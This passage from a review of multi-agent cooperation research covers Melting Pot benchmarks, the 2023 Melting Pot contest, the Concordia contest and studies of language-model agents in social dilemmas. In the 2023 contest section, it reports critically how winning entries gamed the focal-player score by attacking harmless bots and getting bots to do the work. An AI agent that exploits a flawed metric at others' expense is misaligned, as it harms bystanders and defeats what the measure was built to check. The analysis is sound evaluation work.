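Both papers tested three learning algorithms and trained each agent for a billion steps. A3C and V-MPO are general-purpose algorithms. OPRE is a multi-agent method that chooses among broad responses to what other players are doing. In the 2021 paper, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers think this was mainly because of PopArt, a component that helps an algorithm cope with rewards of very different sizes. Only V-MPO had it in the first study, but all three did in the second. If the researchers are right, a technical improvement unrelated to social behavior was enough to change the ranking. The scenarios and computing setup also changed, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a verdict on the algorithms.

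Both studies also included versions of these algorithms trained on the group's shared reward. On average, these agents scored lower than selfish ones. In the 2021 study, two of the three shared-reward versions matched their selfish counterparts during training in the stag hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. With bots as partners, their scores fell closer to those of random play. These agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

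In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random play in both studies. By 2022 they also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of Harvest and the stag hunt, where they had earlier done badly. *Melting Pot 2.0* concludes that success across the suite would require agents that can balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the change in the stag hunt suggests that which kind of training works better also depends on the choice of scenarios.

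Some substrates did not test how well agents played with unfamiliar partners, because the agents had not learned the game. In 2021, no agents did better than random in the cooking games, even with the partners they had trained with.

### How normalization can mislead

Rewards differ so much between games that the researchers convert them to a common scale:

score = (reward − lowest reward)/(highest reward − lowest reward).

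The lowest and highest rewards are those earned by the worst and best agents in the scenario. The researchers added an agent that acts at random and "exploiters" to supply these reference points. Exploiters train directly on the test scenario, with the same bots they face in the test, to maximize their own reward, so their scores should show roughly how much reward is available.

This often worked, but in 16 scenarios of *Melting Pot 2.0* the original exploiter did no better than random play. The researchers found a stronger exploiter for five of these scenarios, all in a game based on rock, paper, scissors. Sometimes the bots were too strong for an untrained agent to learn from. In Cleanup and one version of Harvest, the 2021 exploiters failed because they acted selfishly in games that required cooperation. When the exploiter fails, the best of the tested agents can get a score near 1 even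 if it plays badly.

A very bad random agent has a similar effect. In a simplified example, random play earns −50, the best agent earns 10 and another agent earns 0. The last agent's score is (0 + 50)/(10 + 50) = 0.83, although it has gained nothing. This happened in Coins, Melting Pot's version of the Coin Game. Every algorithm got a high score, but when the researchers watched the agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

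In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the others. The bots could cook well by themselves, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered.

### New partners in familiar worlds

Melting Pot assumes that agents already know the substrate. Policies generally can't move from one substrate to another, because the observations and actions may differ, so researchers train a separate population for each. An average score over the suite therefore measures a training method rather than any single agent's ability to cooperate in 50 different substrates. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which uses a text-based successor to Melting Pot, treats transfer to new partners and to new substrates as separate abilities.

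In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) studied variety in maps and partners separately. They used four games: an orchard game called HarvestPatch, a traffic game, Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In the first experiment, agents trained on between 1 and 10,000 maps and then played on 100 new ones. In all four games, agents trained on more maps did better on the new ones. With about 1,000 training maps, agents did almost equally well on familiar and unfamiliar maps.

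Variety sometimes made agents worse on familiar maps. The table shows their skill ratings in Capture the Flag, where a higher number is better.

| Training maps | Familiar map | New maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

In HarvestPatch, an agent's reward also depended on how the rest of its group had trained. The highest rewards went to agents that had trained on one map and joined a group trained on 10,000. Agents trained on many maps did worst when they joined a group trained on one.

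In the second experiment, McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents on a single map, and also populations of 16 in Capture the Flag. They measured a population's diversity as the probability that two of its agents, chosen at random, would act differently in the same situation. Larger populations were more diverse in every game. When the researchers mixed agents from different populations, those from larger populations did better in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. The gain was substantial from one agent to two, and smaller with each further increase. Population size made no significant difference to performance in HarvestPatch or the traffic game.

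HarvestPatch is the only social dilemma among the four games, so this result is a reason not to assume that more varied partners will make agents cooperate better. But the diversity measure counts differences in individual actions, and agents can act differently while following much the same strategy. Earlier research found that populations with varied preferences about sharing did benefit in HarvestPatch, so the kind of diversity may matter more than the amount.

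The experiment with maps shows transfer only to new layouts of a game whose rules stay the same, which is a much weaker result than transfer to a new game.

### How later papers use the suite

Many papers use Melting Pot's worlds without its full test. In *CoDreamer*, Toledo and Prorok (2024) trained agents that communicate and learn a model of their environment. They used four of the original games but left out the test scenarios, so the agents never played with unfamiliar partners. They also gave every agent the sum of all rewards, which removed any conflict of interest. They state that they were studying cooperative performance, not social generalization. Their agents outperformed similar ones that could not communicate.

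Qiu and colleagues did test with bots, but in only one scenario for each of six substrates. Their method, RPM, saves earlier versions of the agents and sorts them by how much reward they earned in training. At the start of some episodes, it fills the players' places with saved policies from randomly chosen reward levels, so agents meet both weak and strong partners. Compared with drawing saved policies without regard to level, sorting raised the average reward with the bot from 0.22 to 0.76 in a game where players have to choose the same color, but only from 9.78 to 10.56 in the prisoner's dilemma.

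The researchers report that RPM improved on MAPPO, one of the algorithms that did well in StarCraft, by an average of about 402 percent. Low baseline scores can inflate such a percentage. RPM also depends on how finely it divides the reward levels, and the best division varied between games. The researchers compared several divisions by their scores in the test scenarios, but choosing a division that way would fit the method to the test.

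*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers even less of the suite, with two scenarios of one Harvest substrate, and reports the best of ten training runs. Advantage Alignment's normalized score was 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94. A score of 1 equals the exploiter's reward, so higher scores are possible. The training groups of five current agents and two older versions closely resembled the test groups of five focal players and two bots.

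The method has a weight that sets how strongly an agent considers its effects on others. With a low weight, agents ate apples as fast as they could. With a medium weight, they guarded their own bushes and zapped intruders, and this policy got the highest test score. With a high weight, they moved between bushes and left some apples on each. This was the most cooperative policy the method found and produced the best result for the group, but it scored lower on the test than the medium-weight policy.

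More recent work has continued to adapt the suite to other purposes:

- **Different training and test games.** *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six substrates but trains on five and tests on the sixth, so its results aren't comparable with those of the standard test.
- **Selected substrates.** One paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses four substrates, chosen by how much earlier algorithms' scores had varied on them.
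- **Required skills.** *Beyond the high score* (2025) labels the 51 scenarios of a 2023 contest according to which of 16 demands each one makes on agents.
- **Recognizable characters.** *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three substrates to test whether game characters with different personalities behave in distinguishable ways. It calls this "cross-substrate generalization", but what carries over is the training method, and the test does not measure cooperation with new partners.

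A language-model agent came closer to the suite's original purpose. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent based on GPT-4 in 30 scenarios from four substrates. The agent describes its partner's likely strategy in words, uses the description to predict what the partner will do next, and keeps the descriptions that predict well. It had no training on the substrates. The researchers put the rules in its prompt, gave it the map as text and wrote the code that turned its plans into movements.

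The agent beat every other method in all scenarios of a cooking game and two-player rock, paper, scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, some bots defected at first but were willing to cooperate later. The agent punished them by defecting until they changed, and then cooperated. This response to the bots' behavior is better evidence that the agent adapts to its partner than a high score alone.

Even so, OPRE earned more in the prisoner's dilemma overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that it gathered resources more efficiently. They point out that an agent can earn a high reward there by following a fixed rule, such as always defecting or playing tit-for-tat, without working out what kind of partner it faces.

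## The 2023 Melting Pot contest and its hard-coded winner

In 2023, teams competed for $10,000 in prizes by trying to score highest in four Melting Pot games. The winning entry used no learning and instead followed policies that programmers had hard-coded separately for each game, including rules for telling teammates from strangers. The organizers examined how the leading entries had played and found that high-scoring teams had often left the strangers with little.

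### The contest and its score

*Melting Pot Contest*, the organizers' report (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and partners. As usual in Melting Pot, the score was the focal players' average reward and excluded the bots' reward, so it measured how well agents achieved their goals but not whether they promoted social welfare.

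The organizers expected the games themselves to require cooperation. In the contest announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, they wrote that "to attain a high per-capita return, agents must engage in cooperative behaviour". In their later report, they wrote that they chose scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting social welfare. This is a weaker claim, because an agent that can do well by cooperating may do even better in some other way.

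| Game | Players | What players do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 7 | Clean a river so that apples grow, or eat the apples |
| Prisoner's dilemma "in the Matrix" | 8 | Collect resources that commit them to cooperating or defecting, then interact in pairs |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster if their color is common |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls for reward, break through them, and zap other players out of the game for good |

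AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, converted rewards to Melting Pot's common scale, on which the best earlier baseline in each scenario scored 1 and entries could score higher. It averaged the scores within each game and then across the four games, so each game counted for a quarter of the total.

More than 600 people took part. The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline | Episodes per scenario |
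|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 | 4 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 23 | 8 | 20 |
| Final | 51 held-out | 23 | 8 | 80 |

The final test was less strictly held out than these numbers suggest. The 51 final scenarios included the 12 practice ones, and teams had ten days to see their scores on those 12 and adjust their entries. Each team could also submit up to three entries to the final, and only its best score counted. The organizers built the hidden scenarios to resemble the public ones, changing things such as the number of bots or the mix of bot behavior.

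Chance doesn't explain the ranking, however. The leading teams' confidence intervals barely overlapped. When Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, the scores moved closer together but the order stayed the same.

### The winner's rules

The winning team called itself Marlshmallows. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes its rules for each game.

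In Territory, every focal player began with the same routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, so a neighbor that did not perform it had to be a bot. Players could see only about half of the others at the start, so two that met later each had to fire the claiming beam as a signal. Because a bot might also fire it by coincidence, the programmers treated anyone who fired more than eight times as a bot. A focal player needed to signal at most eight times, once to each of the other players.

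Focal players then claimed the nearest wall that was free or belonged to a bot. They navigated with breadth-first search, which finds a shortest path by checking squares in order of distance. The search treated squares that a bot could zap as obstacles. From step 70, focal players broke through walls to reach other rooms. If they could reach a bot, they tried to get it within range of their own zapping beam, taking advantage of the delay before a bot could fire again.

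In Cleanup, focal players lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners, and the rest of the line ate apples for the whole episode. A cleaner left to eat if, over 20 steps, it had seen no dirt or had seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It went back to cleaning after three steps in the field without seeing an apple. This division of labor resembles cooperation and kept apples growing, but it also let the team stop cleaning when bots would do it.

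The rules for Allelopathic Harvest were simpler. Focal players went for the nearest ripe berry, recolored other berries red when none was ripe, and zapped any green player that came within range.

In the prisoner's dilemma, focal players picked up red resources, which stand for defection, whenever they could see any, and green ones otherwise. Once they had two of the same color, they interacted with the nearest available player, regardless of who that player was or how it had behaved before. Several of the public scenarios for this game contain bots that cooperate until someone defects against them a set number of times, then defect for the rest of the episode. Constant defection does badly against such bots and when two focal players meet. Of the eight entries whose abilities the organizers estimated, the winner ranked lowest in this game.

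The contest's rules allowed all of this. Teams could prepare their agents however they liked, and agents could signal through visible actions, though they had no message channel. The programmers improved their policies by watching them play and correcting specific weaknesses. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked well because the four games are easy for people to understand. They also think trained agents might have the advantage in games with more complicated rules.

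### What happened to the background players

The organizers compared the focal players' rewards with those of the bots and watched videos of the 12 best teams. Teams with high focal rewards often left the bots with low ones, and the problem was worst among hard-coded entries. In one Territory episode, two focal players eliminated the only bot and then divided the territory between themselves.

A second example, from Cleanup, is harder to judge. The bots cleaned the river if a focal player began to clean. The focal players first lined up to recognize each other, then cleaned a little to get the bots started and spent the rest of the episode eating apples. The organizers do not regard this as necessarily antisocial. The group got its apples, although the bots did most of the cleaning.

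A low reward for bots isn't always a sign of bad behavior. Some Territory bots are aggressors, and some in the prisoner's dilemma always defect, so agents that defend themselves will reduce those bots' rewards too. An average over all scenarios can't separate self-defense from exploitation, but the winner's rules clearly went beyond self-defense. Focal players were programmed to attack any bot they could reach, and the public scenarios included bots that did nothing. The players used signals to identify teammates, not to tell whether another player was dangerous.

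### Three lessons

Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons from the contest.

The organizers' first conclusion was that hard-coded policies overfitted to the focal score more than learned ones did. They had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and had not considered what programmers might do. This describes the results accurately, but some of the teams that used learning also wanted to exploit the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, Team rookie wanted its agents to cooperate with each other but cooperate only weakly with bots, or even defect against them. In Allelopathic Harvest, it planned to have focal players turn blue, an unpopular color, so that they could recognize each other, but it mixed up the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day. MeltingTeam also considered it ideal to cooperate with teammates and defect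 against bots, but it did not have time to train agents to distinguish the two using images, so it trained agents that cooperated with everyone.

The incentive therefore came from the score, which counted a teammate's reward and ignored a stranger's. A rule against hard-coding would have removed the entries that acted on this incentive best but left the incentive in place. As learning methods improve, trained agents should also get better at acting on it.

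The two highest-ranked teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. The scoring allowed this because it averaged scores over the games and set no upper limit on any of them. For example, an entry that scores 2.4, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.3 in the four games averages 1.2 and beats an entry that scores 1.1 in all of them, although it falls far short of the best baseline in half the games. The organizers believe that ranking teams by their scores in each game would have prevented such wins. They also suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones, and recommend more variety.

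The third lesson is to use several measures of social welfare, because the obvious one can miss the behavior that worried the organizers. As a simplified example, suppose two focal players and a bot each earn 10 in Territory. If the focal players eliminate the bot and share its walls, they earn 15 each and the bot earns nothing.

| Measure | All three share | Bot eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Average focal reward (the contest's score) | 10 | 15 |
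| Total reward of all players | 30 | 30 |
| Lowest reward of any player | 10 | 0 |
| Product of all rewards | 1,000 | 0 |

Total reward, which the organizers had used to define cooperative behavior, doesn't change when the bot disappears. The last two measures, which the organizers mention as alternatives, do change. So would the bots' average reward, which Melting Pot's designers had proposed as a secondary measure in 2021.

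### Estimating abilities from scores

In *Beyond the high score*, five of the contest report's co-authors later examined which abilities lay behind the scores. They used measurement layouts, which are statistical models that infer what a system can do from its results on tasks with known demands. The organizers had already tagged each of the 51 final scenarios with its demands, using 16 tags such as reciprocity or following a local convention. The new analysis kept seven of these tags.

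The model describes each entry by eight numbers between 0 and 1. Seven are abilities, one for each tag, and the eighth is a base rate, ρ, which applies wherever a tag is absent. The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario as follows:

1. For each of the seven tags, take the matching ability θⱼ if the scenario has the tag, and ρ if it doesn't.
2. Multiply the seven numbers together.

Because the numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each number and narrows that range using the entry's actual scores, which the researchers first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

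Under the model, the winner has an estimated base rate of 0.837 and an estimated reciprocity of 0.416. A lower-ranked entry from team 4 has an estimated base rate of 0.806 and an estimated reciprocity of 0.834.

| Scenario | Winner | Team 4's entry |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 0.837⁷ ≈ 0.29 | 0.806⁷ ≈ 0.22 |
| Reciprocity tag only | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 ≈ 0.14 | 0.806⁶ × 0.834 ≈ 0.23 |

The winner has a higher predicted score than team 4's entry when a scenario makes none of the seven demands, but a lower one when it calls for reciprocity. The model's uncertainty doesn't affect this contrast much, since the plausible range for reciprocity is 0.38 to 0.45 for the winner and 0.76 to 0.91 for team 4's entry.

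Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones showed more reciprocity and convention following. Several learned entries had base rates as high as the leaders'. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The researchers consider it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial abilities.

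### How reliable the ability estimates are

The choice of tags affects this conclusion. The researchers removed three of the 16 tags because they marked exactly the same scenarios as others. They dropped six more because scores were not lower where those tags were present, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. The dropped tags included defense and flexibility, and the organizers' earlier analysis had rated the winner highly on both. Selecting tags by their negative correlation with score also makes entries more likely to seem to struggle with the remaining demands.

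The duplicates make the names of the abilities uncertain. Teaching and sanctioning marked the same scenarios, so the ability called "teaching" could just as well be skill at sanctioning. Likewise, "time pressure" could be partner choice or ostracism.

A tag that makes scenarios harder on average can make them easier for a particular entry. The winner's estimated ability as a visitor, meaning a player outnumbered by bots, is 0.974. This is higher than its base rate, so adding the visitor tag to an otherwise untagged scenario raises the winner's predicted score from 0.29 to 0.33. A visitor can earn a lot by exploiting the bots around it, so the high estimate isn't clear evidence of prosocial ability.

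The finding about base rates is partly a product of the model. Because the tags are sparse, the base rate enters many predictions several times, and small differences in it have large effects. In the example above, the base rates are close (0.837 and 0.806), but the predicted scores without tags differ by almost a third. An entry that scores well overall therefore tends to receive a high base rate, whatever the reason for its success.

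The model also does not account for which game an entry is playing. In the public scenarios, bots that reciprocate appear only in Cleanup and the prisoner's dilemma. If the held-out scenarios followed the same pattern, an entry that plays those two games badly would appear to lack reciprocity. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the effect of the game because they had too little data.

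The model did not fit some entries well. For two low-ranked entries, it predicted no better than always guessing the average score. The researchers reported ability profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. More flexible prediction methods were slightly more accurate overall, but they also did poorly on several entries, which suggests that the tags miss something important about how those agents played.

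*Beyond the high score* claims that the profiles "predict future performance within the Melting Pot suite", but its test supports a weaker claim. For most entries, the researchers had 816 average scores, 16 for each scenario, and used 653 to fit the model and 163 to test it. Neither number is a multiple of 16, so scores from the same scenario must have appeared in both sets. The model therefore predicted further episodes of scenarios it had already used. Holding out whole scenarios, or an entire game, would have better tested whether the estimated abilities apply to other scenarios or games.

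The organizers' direct observations are stronger evidence about the winner than the model is, because the organizers had the winner's rules, the bots' rewards and recordings of play. The estimate of low reciprocity agrees with the winner's rules for the prisoner's dilemma, which favor defection and don't depend on a partner's past behavior. The model is more useful for learned entries, whose policies are harder to read, and researchers used it again for a 2024 contest between language-model agents.

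### What the learned entries achieved

Trivedi and colleagues still consider the contest a success. It attracted independent researchers and people new to the field, and several learned entries beat the earlier baselines. They see these entries as "significant community-driven progress" on learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

Beating the baselines was an achievement. Different algorithms had been best in different scenarios, so an average above 1 is harder to reach than the average of any single earlier algorithm. The report's appendix describes the entries of five of the top six teams, and three of those entries used learning.

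But the designers of the learned entries also decided much of what their agents would do. Team rookie combined a network trained on the group's total reward with prewritten strategies for some of the games. Team Tess-v1 wrote a new reward function for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents got 30 points for interacting after choosing to cooperate and 1 for picking up a cooperative resource. In Territory, they got 1 point for eliminating another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. In Cleanup, the team recorded which agents had cleaned recently and rewarded them whenever anyone ate an apple, which connected cleaning to its later benefit by hand.

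MeltingTeam used similar learning methods in all four games but changed the rewards to suit each one. Its prisoner's dilemma agents learned from a payoff table that gave 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for every other outcome. That table removes both greed and fear as reasons to defect, so the objection to added rewards in Cleanup and Harvest applies here too.

These entries show that teams could train better agents for four games they knew well. Judging whether those agents cooperate also requires looking at the bots' rewards, and the organizers found that learned entries had the same problem there as hard-coded ones, though less severely. They conclude that Melting Pot remains unsolved and that future contests should measure the effect on background players. The announcement on the website of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that hosted the contest, had also named a more modest goal,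 to find out what kinds of solutions the current definitions of cooperative intelligence would produce. The contest met that goal, largely because the organizers published how their own score had failed.

The score did not fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where MeltingTeam found that agents that always cooperated generally earned more for the focal population than agents that always defected. This is probably largely because the designers had filled the game with bots that retaliate.

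## Cooperation among language-model agents

A language-model agent plays a game by reading a description of it and writing its move, usually without having been trained to play it. The description, called the prompt, is part of the environment, so researchers who use the same payoffs but different words are testing their agents in different environments. Language models are also trained on enormous amounts of text, which may describe the game and the behavior that researchers expect to see in it. For example, this text very probably includes accounts of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, whereas a Q-learner starts with no information about the game.

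### How wording changes cooperation

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much the format of a prompt matters. Pairs of agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Every prompt described the agent as a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff, but the description was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table of labels and values. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

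GPT-5.2 pairs that received the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those that received the prose. The effect of format varied widely between models.

| Model | Effect of format on cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 also played against a program that always cooperates. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose. Defecting against this program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. The agents with the table must therefore have defected, and those with the prose cooperated, in practically every round.

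DeepSeek showed almost no difference, but so would a model that always made the same move, so the result does not necessarily indicate a stable disposition that takes the situation into account. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation, while changing how agents saw the history of play mostly changed it by less than 10 points. Ye and colleagues warn researchers who use language models to simulate people, but their warning applies equally to claims about the agents themselves.

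Other experiments also found that wording affects how agents behave. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), the wording of a pre-filled answer mattered more than the choice of model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents received a score for how similar they were to their partner, and they cooperated less when the prompt expressed it as a difference ("10 percent different" instead of "90 percent similar").

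Evidence is mixed on whether the size of payoffs affects cooperation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often agents cooperated, even though it leaves the dilemma unchanged. The size of the change depended on the language of the prompt, but the translations also worded the objective differently. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cooperation hardly depended on the exact payoffs.

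Some models barely react to their environment. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model always cooperated under both conditions tested, and calling the moves "blue" and "yellow" did not remove the models' excess cooperation. Wording therefore does not always determine whether models cooperate. But unconditional cooperation is not reciprocity, and any partner can exploit it.

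### The 2024 Concordia contest

In 2024, NeurIPS hosted a successor to the Melting Pot contest for language-model agents. The organizers describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). In Concordia, agents state in ordinary language what they want to do, and a game master decides what happens as a result. The contest had five substrates:

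| Substrate | What players do |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub with friends who prefer different ones |
| Haggling | Negotiate prices at a market |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders |

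Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all using the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the surrounding code, which selected the model's input and could keep records or do calculations. This kept teams with more money from winning by using a better model.

The organizers scored agents in 14 held-out scenarios from 0 (the lowest score theoretically possible) to 1 (the highest). The average was 0.426, though in one scenario agents came close to 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than the organizers' baseline, called the rational agent.

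The designers built most scenarios to elicit cooperation. They divided the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, then created partners based on common human behavior, such as naive altruists, stubborn players and people who cooperate if others do. An agent was supposed to do well in these scenarios only if it found and used opportunities for mutual gain. This corrected a fault of the 2023 contest, whose scoring rewarded teams for exploiting strangers. But it also meant that cooperating was usually in an agent's own interest, so a high score wouldn't show that an agent cooperates when exploiting others would benefit it more. The organizers included some uncooperative partners in the final to see whether agents could adapt.

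The final scenarios changed the story's time and place, the number of players and the partners, who included the leading agents of other teams. Although the five kinds of problem stayed the same, several participants reported much higher scores during development than in the final, and the organizers suspect that teams had fitted their agents to the public scenarios. The contest therefore showed weak transfer to new versions of familiar problems, and did not test transfer to new kinds of problem.

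Before the 2023 contest began, the organizers labeled each substrate with the abilities it required, so the labels were not chosen selectively during the later analysis. They found that agents scored 10 to 20 points lower where a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. However, five substrates are too few to separate these abilities. Every substrate except Haggling carries the persuasion label, so an agent that was good at haggling would look bad at persuasion. Only Reality Show requires following conventions, and only Pub Coordination requires coordination.

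The average of 0.426 comes from code built around a small model from 2024 that sometimes failed to produce relevant answers, so it is weak evidence about current agents. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), frontier models did about as well as people in a game of conquest where players negotiate agreements that nobody enforces. The game requires much of the skill that Concordia tested, but players can also use the agreements to mislead each other, so success isn't evidence of a cooperative disposition.

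### The same models under different rules

A more direct test with newer models comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They put six models through four social dilemmas and told every agent to maximize its own points. When the agents played only once, the five newer models defected almost every time. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The researchers then added rules that give selfish players a reason to cooperate:

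- **Repetition.** Partners stay together, and after each round there is an 80 percent chance of another.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but agents see how their new partner has behaved. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public and depends on how many players use it.
- **Contracts.** Agents can agree to pay each other depending on what each does.

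The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what agents get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
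| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models and their instructions were the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that whether these agents cooperate depends on the rules. Contracts change the payoffs, as added rewards did in Cleanup and Harvest, but the agents proposed and voted on the contracts themselves, and the contracts only transferred points from one agent to another.

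Theory does not explain the differences in cooperation between the rules. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation. In their prisoner's dilemma (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), for example, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, and they used 80 percent. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, and most agents stayed close to it under reputation.

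The agents usually justified their choices by their own payoffs, which suggests that they were self-interested and took the rules into account. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because in the prisoner's dilemma reputation worked better when another round was less likely, even though a selfish player then has less reason to cooperate. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect that this may be partly because the game appears often in training text.

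### Conventions and data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model has already seen the test, or its answers, in training. Researchers disagree about whether it explains one of the best-known reports of emergent behavior among language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game:

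1. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters.
2. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
3. Each agent sees its own last five interactions before choosing again.

With each of four models, groups of agents settled on a single letter, although nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group. The researchers conclude that AI systems "can autonomously develop social conventions without explicit programming". The agents had no incentive to defect, since each could gain only by matching its partner. The experiment therefore tested coordination, but not whether agents would give up a private advantage.

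The researchers also report that, with only two letters to choose from, agents showed no preference at first but had begun to favor one by their third interaction. A large enough minority of agents that always used another letter could overturn an established convention, but displacing a letter that the group favored took a larger minority.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. First, a rule in the simulation's code reduces an agent's stock of words to the last one that matched, which by itself makes further matches on that word more likely. Second, the agents could be reproducing material about such games from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg showed the payoff rules to 14 models and asked whether they recognized the game, what to do after a success and how play would end. Most models identified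 a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would converge, though the models were less reliable on this question.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers answer that the rule about words is standard in naming games. They also point out that the prompt describes a game against one opponent, and that every model they asked assumed this. Repeating a successful choice works well with a single partner. In a population, however, different pairs first agree on different letters, and the group would never reach a consensus if every pair stuck to its choice.

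The reply is convincing on the two less obvious results. An agent that knows coordination games converge can't infer from this which letter to prefer, and a model that only repeated the textbook answer would keep using the established convention when a minority challenged it. The objection still weakens the main claim, because no agent had to discover that repeating a successful choice is sensible, although asking models about a game can't show that this knowledge determined their moves.

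Later work attributes these conventions partly to the payoffs and partly to the models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that rewarding agents for matching is known to produce conventions. It also discusses a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who simulated very large populations using choice probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, every population that reached consensus settled on the same word, because interaction amplified preferences that the models had acquired in training. However, explicit payoffs are not essential, since *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes 24 GPT-4o agents that agreed on a name without any rewards.

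### Sharing a limited resource

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tests whether language-model agents can use a shared resource sustainably, much as Harvest does for learning agents. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) separates what agents know from how well they coordinate. Each of its 16 agents had one job to finish within four rounds, using either of two servers. Server B could handle two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, with room for six, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

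Adding 69 words to the prompt to explain that A might recover and would then stay available cut missed deadlines by 29 percentage points with GPT-6 Luna and 37 points with Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with a similarly long reminder of the existing rules. The layout of the status report also mattered. In a test where all agents had so far used B, about 1 percent tried A after reading the explanation with a compact report. With a longer report that gave each server its own observation time, 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of Haiku agents tried A. Without the explanation, no agent tried A in 1,152 decisions.

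Good information then created a new problem. The researchers set up a final round with nine unfinished jobs and showed everyone a record of a successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

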